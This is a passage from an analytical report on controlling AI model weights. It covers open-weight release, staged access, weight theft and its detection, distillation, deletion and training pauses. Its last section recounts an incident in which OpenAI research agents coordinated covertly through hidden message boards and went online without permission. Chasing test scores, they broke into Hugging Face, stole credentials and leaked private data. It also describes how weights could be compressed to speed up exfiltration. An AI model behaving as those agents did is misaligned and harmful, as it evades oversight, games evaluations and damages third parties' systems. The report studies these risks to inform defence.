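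They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. The greater obstacle may be finding good training material. The harmless stand-in material cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how good an attacker's material would have to be.

The models in the experiment were small and weak by current standards. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data. Filtering also seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. A model can produce abuse without having been trained on it, and in earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text did not make models reliably safer. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without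 dangerous material might become "naive" and fail to recognise a malicious request.

Results at larger scale are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and suspect that success depends heavily on the details. They could not make precise comparisons because developers often do not publish how much they removed or how much computing power the filtering took.

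### Attacking the model before others can

A developer can also find out in advance how dangerous a determined attacker could make its model. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse in biology and hacking and compared the altered versions with other open and closed models. Bengio and colleagues write that these versions did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high capability.

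Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open models of the time, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, but published the weights after judging that the most dangerous version it could produce stayed below its own threshold.

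A test of this kind measures the danger without reducing it. The estimate can also become outdated, because attackers can later apply better training methods and data to the same published weights. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons, in testimony that Zhang cites, that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If an estimate turns out to be too low, the developer of a hosted model can restrict access, but an estimate for published weights has to be right from the day of release for as long as people keep copies.

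In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy the American company published in July 2026, describes another case. The company trained versions of its two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, and tested them on weapons-related science and hacking. Four outside organisations also examined the models. The altered versions did no better than open models already available to download, so Thinking Machines concluded that publishing was unlikely to add material risk. That argument depends on comparable models already being available. The company accepts that it will have to change its approach as its models approach the frontier.

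### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking ability

Hacking is harder to filter than biology, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. NIST, the US standards agency, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better at writing exploit code than the strongest open model of June 2026. TechInformed gives the scores as 32 per cent for K3 and 24 per cent for the earlier model. On 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models in the comparison did so on about 20. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights.

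Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid about a sixth of the gain the new training would have brought, and Moonshot still released a model much better at hacking than its predecessor.

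Maier says K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If that is right, the removal affected only the later training, and the model still has whatever K3 learned about attacks during pretraining. That would make it a weaker measure than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, in which the models were never trained on the material. Someone with suitable data could also try to train the missing skill back in. Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the ability and reporting it, which Maier calls unusual for a model launch. The company offered the model through its own apps and interface in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. That schedule gave it less than two weeks to watch how people used the model and reconsider releasing the weights.

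### Releasing in stages

A developer that intends to publish can use the time before publication to learn how people use and misuse the model. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access only when the evidence supports it, and to choose at each point the most open form that the evidence allows. The company lists several forms of access, which differ in how easily a developer can retreat from them:

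| Form of access | What the developer can learn | How it can retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Early use by a few trusted defenders | Which weaknesses in other people's systems the model can find, while there is time to fix them | Close the accounts |
| Fine-tuning by vetted defenders on the developer's servers | How people adapt the model, and whether they can build good defensive tools from it | Close the accounts and delete the adapted versions |
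| Study of the model's inner workings by vetted researchers | How easily its safeguards fail and how capable it can become without them | Simple if the weights stay on the developer's machines, uncertain if researchers receive copies |
| Monitored use by the public | How people try to misuse it in practice | Restrict it, roll it back or switch it off |
| Publication of the weights | What researchers find and what people choose to share | None, for copies already made |

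Giving defenders early access can also make later publication safer, even if the model itself does not change, because attackers who download a comparable model later cannot exploit flaws that have already been repaired. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave a small group of trusted organisations access first, so that they could prepare before attackers had anything similar.

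Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped the release at any point before publishing the weights.

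Offering monitored access before publishing the weights reveals misuse only by people who are willing to be watched or don't realise that they are. Someone planning a serious attack can wait for the weights. A trial period with little detected misuse is therefore better evidence about careless and casual users than about the most dangerous ones, so there is reason to combine it with tests in which the developer acts as the attacker.

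Each step also gives more people a chance to misuse the model, and a slow process may leave defenders practising on an outdated one. Thinking Machines says the sequence need not end in publication. It promises a more detailed framework, but has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one form of access to the next, or what finding would stop the process. The company has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the steps it recommends. Even so, hosted fine-tuning does let customers adapt a model while the developer can still revoke access.

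Engineers have looked for ways to let people run a model themselves without holding all of it. In one design, part of the model stays on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. Another design encrypts the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

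### What people gain from open weights

Most of the benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. Researchers can study the internals of a published model, which they cannot do through a chat window. According to Thinking Machines, such work has taught people much of what they know about how shallow refusals are, and developers need that knowledge to build something better. Outsiders can check a developer's claims instead of trusting them. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company may have retired a hosted model by then.

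Organisations can build on a published model that they could never have afforded to train. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, which large developers may not consider worthwhile. A hospital or government office can run the model on its own machines and keep confidential records in the building. Security teams can do the same when they investigate an attack, without sending details of their weaknesses to another company. Publication also spreads influence over the technology beyond a few firms and countries.

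Nobody has measured these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, so they argued from the value of open-source software and open science, which is large. Most published models are too weak to be dangerous, and for these Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept.

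Some users benefit from the fact that published weights cannot be withdrawn. Customers of Fable 5 lost access within hours because of a government letter about a dispute they had no part in. People who had built their work around GPT-4o had two weeks' notice before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. If these users had been running downloaded models, neither the company nor the government could have taken the models away. Tse and colleagues list reduced dependence on any single provider as an advantage of open models. This matters most to those with reason to distrust whoever controls the server, such as a business in a country that might come under sanctions or a newspaper whose government would like to silence it.

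If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the model's faults would also have been permanent. People who had grown attached to it, including any it was harming, could have kept using it indefinitely, regardless of what was later discovered about its effects.

Saved copies of the largest models give only limited protection against a government shutdown. Someone who has Kimi K3 on a hard drive still needs a cluster of expensive chips to run it. Most people will rent those chips, and a government can order the rental company to stop providing them.

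## Theft of model weights and copying through outputs

Theft, unlike publication, gives a model's weights to one new owner, who has reasons to keep the theft secret. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that selling public access to a stolen model would rarely pay, because the thief could not match the chips and scale of the company that made it. Banerjee also expects a developer that discovers a theft to tighten its security, which would make the next model harder to steal.

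The developer may never find out about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The time to detection, which is part of the exposure time, can therefore last indefinitely. A developer that does find out is in a slightly better position than one that has published its weights, since there may be only one stolen copy and a court might be able to order its seizure. That chance is lost if the thief is a foreign government or if anyone uploads the file.

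### What the thief still needs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights are the most valuable thing to steal because they are the product of expensive chips, data and research. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but might be able to work that out from the weights themselves.

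The low price per token applies only if the thief already has somewhere to run the model. Any leading model requires a cluster of chips, software to divide the work among them, and staff to keep the system running. Some governments already have these. A criminal group would probably have to rent the chips, and the rental company might notice. The number of chips also limits what the thief can do, because answering one chemist's questions takes far less computing power than running thousands of agents at once.

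A stolen model loses commercial value quickly, so anyone who steals one to get ahead has to use it soon. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that took $100 million of computing would cost about $12.5 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Leads over competitors are also short. A Politico article of June 2026, quoted by Currier (2026), said the United States had at most six to 12 months before China could compete with its newest models.

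A stolen model that can guide someone through making a pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear. A model's hacking ability probably becomes less dangerous sooner, because software makers fix the flaws the model can find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model, and a thief who learned those techniques would still know them after losing every copy.

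### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common vocabulary for protecting weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories and include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors in the real world.

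The researchers divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. A developer at a given level should be able to keep out that class and all the weaker ones:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals looking for an easy target;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee;
- SL4: ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations;
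- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. If a class scored above 1 on a vector, the matching security level has to include a defence against that vector. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. The scores describe a single attempt on an average technology company, so the risk is higher for a developer that faces many attempts. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states, and they generally saw insiders as a significant danger.

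RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people access them, so that there are fewer places where a theft could happen. They also include hiring outsiders to test the defences as a real attacker would.

### Where the leading developers stand

Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people trying to make SL5 possible for American developers. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 or were approaching SL3, while a few might have had parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their own laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That suggests some progress, but both figures are outside estimates, and the companies keep most details of their defences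 secret.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 and later models. Anthropic reviewed that security in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which the security blog rud.is summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. It says no leading developer can stop those attackers yet.

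The report lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version and did not say which six. This is sensible because thieves might read the report, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to judge how well the weights are protected.

Developers' plans mostly stop short of the top security level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to protect weights in 11 companies' published policies. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 to SL4, and AI Lab Watch notes that it reserves SL4 for AI that does AI research with almost no human involvement.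 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the third version of Anthropic's policy as requiring protection against insiders and recommending SL4 to the industry. Since the August report excludes sophisticated insiders, the protection so far seems to cover only less capable ones.

No developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a leading closed model. However, RAND cites press reports of two leaks, from Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024, and counts at least one as the irreversible loss of a model that was then among the best available. Both leaks became public, but someone who stole a model for private use would try to keep the theft secret. The Californian broadcaster KQED, reporting on AI systems that had escaped their test environments, notes that no rule in force requires developers to disclose such failures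 to the public. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

Anthropic disclosed a case of unauthorised access in April 2026. According to rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, and had access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the exposure came before detection. The company said that nobody had reached the weights. Revoking the key was enough because the contractors could only send requests to the models. If they had copied the weights, they would still have had the copy after Anthropic revoked the key.

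### Slowing a theft while someone can still stop it

Weights are far larger than most of the secrets a company keeps, and a developer can use this by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Anthropic included such limits in its 2025 protections. The basic calculation is:

transfer time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Transferring it at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, which leaves staff little time to respond to an alert. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

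A developer cannot set the limit on outgoing data below what its users need. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, an average of nearly 280 megabits per second, and at that speed a terabyte takes eight hours to send. If each user also gets an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video, the traffic is about 38,000 times as large. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that send out sound and pictures. A developer can set the strictest limits before release, because a model that only a thousand testers use for text needs one hundred-thousandth of the public service's text traffic.

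A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the model first. Engineers normally compress a model only as far as it still runs well, but a thief can go further and repair some of the damage with extra training. Brown and colleagues estimate that this could cut the time for a theft from months to days. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold, and after repair it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 before. A model of 7 billion parameters, compressed about tenfold and given much less repair training, fell from 70.5 per cent to 48.5. The paper also suggests that larger models could perhaps be compressed more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals, and the researchers did not fully test whether such a model would still work.

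At sixteenfold compression, the 93 days become less than six. Whether the developer can stop the theft in that time depends on how well it watches for one. Brown and colleagues assume that the chance of detection, p, is the same every day, so the chance that a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. For the one-terabyte example this gives:

| Chance of detection each day | Unnoticed for 93 days | Unnoticed for 6 days |
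|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 94% |
| 5% | Under 1% | 74% |

The paper assumes 0.1 per cent, and at that rate a developer would probably miss even the slow transfer. At 5 per cent it would almost certainly catch the slow transfer but would still miss the compressed one about three times in four. Limits on outgoing data therefore help a developer much more if it also has good monitoring. In practice the chance of detection would vary, since a thief who sends more data each day is presumably easier to notice.

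Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Extra training made a model only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also tested a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times should not fit together. An attacker could undo much of the rearrangement for a single layer of the network with little effort, but reassembling a whole model was much harder.

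### Tracing a stolen copy

Brown and colleagues' preferred defence was a forensic watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the weights. The developer gives each copy a different pattern, which records when the copy was made and in which data centre or on which server. Adding the pattern to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. Further training on 1.2 million tokens damaged less than 3 per cent of the pattern, and an error-correcting code recovered all the recorded information.

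That result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology to their filtered models, they trained them on about 300 million tokens, roughly 250 times as many as in this test. Brown and colleagues also did not test whether someone who knew about the watermark could remove it. So far, the method seems good enough to catch a thief who doesn't try to remove the watermark.

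A watermark can prove where a suspicious model came from. The developer can then find and close the gap in its security, and ask a court or a hosting site to act against whoever has the model. That risk might deter a company from selling products built on stolen weights.

But the developer needs the weights to read the watermark. If the thief keeps them on a private server and gives outsiders only the model's answers, or nothing at all, the developer can't check for it. A watermark is therefore little threat to a government that steals a model for secret use. Even after a successful trace, the copy keeps working until somebody takes it away.

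### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which trains another model on a hosted model's answers, doesn't require access to the hosted model's weights. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but many forbid customers from distilling them to build a competitor.

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through their outputs on a large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that such copying is the core of how they develop AI.

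Some of the advisory's dates do not fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates are at least imprecise. The agencies are also describing their own country's main competitor in AI.

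The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights it then published. If so, some of Fable 5's abilities are now in a file that anyone can keep. Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off completely in June 2026, but even a permanent shutdown would not have removed anything from Moonshot's training data or from K3. The advisory does not say how much of K3's ability came from Fable 5, and Moonshot also did a great deal of its own training.

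Distillation is a limited substitute for theft. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the original. Miles Brundage made a similar point about DeepSeek's R1 in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025. He did not consider it proven that DeepSeek had distilled R1 partly from OpenAI's o1, but even if it had, he wrote, R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

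A developer can make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of Fable 5's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of what Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. According to rud.is, the company tested these measures by training other models on the altered text. Those models improved less at coding and hacking than they would have with the original text, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet consider the defences highly robust against someone determined to get around them.

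The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. An honest customer mistakenly suspected of copying could then get worse answers without knowing why. None of these measures affects answers that a copier has already saved.

Anthropic's August report predicts that stealing model weights will become more attractive as developers block other ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as distillation.

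### Whether anyone can keep a state out

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. Some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and introduce. Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think states will always get in, or that keeping them out would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

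Brundage takes their case seriously. An attacker needs only one of many possible ways in to work, and a state can spend enormous sums. The Stuxnet operation, in which the United States and Israel sabotaged an Iranian nuclear site, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from a US government agency. Security also slows a company down by limiting how many people can work on a model. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company that halved its research speed to improve security could soon lose its lead.

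Brundage proposes that developers protect less and concentrate on the weights. A developer will struggle to keep its research ideas secret, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence. Weights are easier to protect, because nobody can memorise trillions of numbers and even most researchers at an AI company can work without direct access to them. For the most sensitive models, Brundage proposes strict controls on what may pass through a data centre's cables, approval by several people before any weights leave it, and armed guards. Other models would get less protection. Governments would help pay for the security research, since every developer would benefit from it.

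Brundage also points to things that people already protect well. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, even though governments keep these weapons ready for use. Companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys behind secure internet connections, even though billions of people rely on them.

Neither comparison fits a popular AI model very well. A nuclear weapon stays in storage, and a cryptographic key is small enough to stay inside one specially built device. The weights of a popular model have to be on many chips at once to handle requests from the public. The nearest equivalent to the key's device is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. RAND recommends it, but Brundage concedes that the available versions could not yet handle models as large as those companies offer. Both examples still show that people can protect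 something valuable while using it, if they spend enough and design the system for that purpose.

Brundage's standard for success, that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it, is also easier to meet than perfect security. Meeting it could deter a rival with its own chips and researchers, which would then have good reason to train its own model. It gives less protection against a country that could run a stolen model but cannot train a leading one at any price.

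Thiergart also thinks the effort is worthwhile, but is less confident that a company could operate normally at SL5. Reaching that level would mean making AI companies' systems radically simpler and perhaps disconnecting some of them from outside networks. Thiergart lists it as an open question whether a developer at SL5 could still run a model for users at all. AI companies also could not easily adopt the usual government methods, because security clearances take too long and many of their most important engineers are not US citizens.

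RAND and Brundage disagree less than they seem to, because RAND assessed internet-connected models as of 2024, while Brundage argues for technology that could protect a few models later. Until that technology exists, a developer seriously worried about a state stealing a particular model can keep it on an isolated network. The developer would then earn nothing from public use of the model, and would have to hope that its competitors were equally careful with theirs.

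## Training, keeping and testing a dangerous model

A dangerous model needs guarding for as long as its weights exist, even on an isolated network. METR drew on this in January 2025 to argue that stopping a training run is different from ending a model's use. Taking a model off its public interface stops outsiders from misusing it there, and ending staff use ends the risks from internal use. But after a developer stops a training run, it still has the weights it has already made, and a thief could take them.

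METR criticised safety policies that relied on testing models before public release, as carmakers crash-test a car before selling it. Such tests make sense if the main danger comes from customers, but a powerful model can cause harm before release if a thief steals it, an employee misuses it, or the model itself acts against its developer's wishes during training or internal use. METR pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone uses their work. It asked AI developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and secure the weights they already had before making more powerful models.

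The risk of theft builds up over time. If the chance of theft is p in each year, the chance of at least one theft in T years is:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a model's weights being stolen is 2 per cent a year. A developer that keeps the weights for ten years then faces an 18 per cent chance of theft, while one that deletes them after six months faces a 1 per cent chance. In reality the risk would change from year to year, because some thieves would lose interest as the model aged.

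### Deleting the weights

METR's argument concerns a developer that stops training but keeps the weights. If the developer instead deletes every copy before anyone else gets one, nobody can steal the model, so in that case training is easier to undo than publication.

Deleting every copy of a dangerous model takes good record-keeping. A training run produces many checkpoints, and one saved a day before the end may be nearly as dangerous as the finished model. There may also be backups, fine-tuned versions, smaller models that the developer distilled from the original, and copies on researchers' laptops. A developer that keeps its copies on a few monitored systems, as RAND advises, will find them easier to delete, but it will still struggle to prove to outsiders that no copy remains.

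If someone has already stolen the weights, deleting them removes only the developer's copy. This could make matters worse, because the thief would still have the model but the people defending against it could no longer study it.

The developer also still has its training code, its data and employees who remember what worked, so it could train a similar model again. If training methods keep improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, a later attempt would need much less computing power than the first. Deleting the code and data as well would slow the developer down, but its staff would still remember the main ideas.

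A company that hears about a rival model's new ability learns that the ability is possible, and may spend more on trying to reproduce it. It may also be close already. OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be about as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If so, deleting one dangerous model delays the danger by roughly its developer's lead over other companies.

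US regulators have ordered companies to destroy models before, though for privacy reasons. In 2021, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settlement required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with customers' pictures and to confirm this in a sworn statement. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

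These orders show that a regulator can make a company delete a trained model as well as the data behind it. But the FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used, so a company could still build the same kind of model again with lawfully obtained pictures. If the model itself were dangerous, a deletion order would accomplish little unless it also covered retraining. The FTC also relied heavily on each company's own account of what it had deleted. That may be good enough for a photo app, but a company ordered to destroy a model worth billions would have far more reason to keep a copy.

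Developers also have legitimate reasons for keeping old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited users who value particular models, researchers who want to study older ones, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. Deletion is irreversible too, so a developer that is unsure about these considerations has a reason to wait.

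A developer can compromise by encrypting a dangerous model's weights and taking them offline. The weights are then useless without the key, which is far easier to guard. If the developer later decides to get rid of the model, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless at once. This doesn't help with copies made before the encryption, and the developer has to trust itself not to use the key when a competitor catches up.

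### Safeguards before release and during development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly addresses METR's criticism. It is the company's policy for AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
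| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
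| AI research | Is worth a good mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Can do AI research fully automatically |
| When safeguards must be in place | Security against theft during development, protection against misuse before release | During development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |

At the High level, OpenAI may keep training a model while it prepares protections for the public. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

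The Critical threshold sensibly covers models that exist only inside the company. But OpenAI finds out that a model has reached the threshold by testing it, when the dangerous weights already exist. The halt prevents the model from becoming more capable but does not require OpenAI to delete the existing weights, and the company itself decides when its new safeguards are good enough to continue.

In 2025 OpenAI also foresaw that models with strong hacking skills might get around the isolation and monitoring meant to contain them, which could leave the company unable to track any other risk. When a model's hacking ability reaches the High level, the policy therefore requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misbehavior in place before using the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI was still applying the same thresholds in September 2026, though it had announced in August that it would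 revise the policy to cover training and release together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that reached only the High level for hacking, and a more capable research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) described the research model as an internal prototype it had never intended to release, so a safety policy based on testing before release might never have applied to it.

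The trouble began during training in May, two months before the break-in, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. On 26 May one of them reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours that month, but the company did not stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the evaluation also continued despite an alert in June. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their practice environment, and OpenAI found that this cheating became more common during one of the runs that contributed to the research model.

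On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also deleted the messages. The people in charge of the repair either didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its importance. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations and kept running agents with the same tendencies, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board.

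METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had wrongly assumed that the scoring software checked how they got their answers, so the break-in gained them nothing.

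The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also collected passwords and other credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, including its messaging platform. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. Between 13 and 19 July, agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

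Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. By then the attack was largely over. Hugging Face's staff had stopped the activity they found on their systems, and many of the agents' test runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI began shutting down the remaining runs on 19 July, connected them to the break-in the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

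OpenAI took about eight days to detect the break-in, counting from the agents' first access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, or 54 days counting from the first unauthorised internet access in May. The company later calculated that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI already used monitors of this kind on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations.

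OpenAI had also left off most of the protections that customers get, to measure the most the models could do. When it later repeated the test conditions with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, it found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A test of this kind can be more dangerous than public use of the same model, because the developer deliberately removes the restraints, sets the hardest tasks it can find, and may watch less closely, expecting the work to stay internal.

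METR's account has limits. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they would cover, which excluded the events during training in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says the company removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where indicated in the text. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of how the events began and how the company responded.

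### What deleting the research model would not undo

OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, but did not announce deleting it. These steps greatly reduce the chance that the model will do more harm, and leave open the possibility of studying it later.

If OpenAI had deleted every copy on 21 July, Hugging Face would still have had to trace the intrusion, replace the stolen credentials and repair the flaws. The private data that went into a public dataset is harder to recover, because taking the dataset down would not remove any copies people had already saved. Waghmare and Sufi would put that disclosure in their last class, which covers consequences that nobody can recall.

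METR wrote in January 2025 that ending internal use of a model ends the risk of further harm from that use. That is true, but as this incident shows, ending use cannot reverse what the model has already done to other people's systems. The incident also supports METR's wider point that a model can endanger outsiders before its developer offers it to anyone. Rules written for products may not cover such a model. The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting requirements may not apply to the research model, even though it did most of the work in the incident.

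The damage was limited, and OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to the makers of the software. The resulting repairs will protect others from criminals who might have found the same flaws. But the harm was small by chance, not because anyone at OpenAI had arranged it. The agents were trying to pass a test and happened to be looking for information about scoring.

### Pausing training in July and August

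Stopping a training run is technically simple. The developer saves a checkpoint, frees the chips and can continue later from the same place, so a pause delays the work but destroys little of it. Until 2026, outsiders could only guess whether a leading company would accept the delay. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety.

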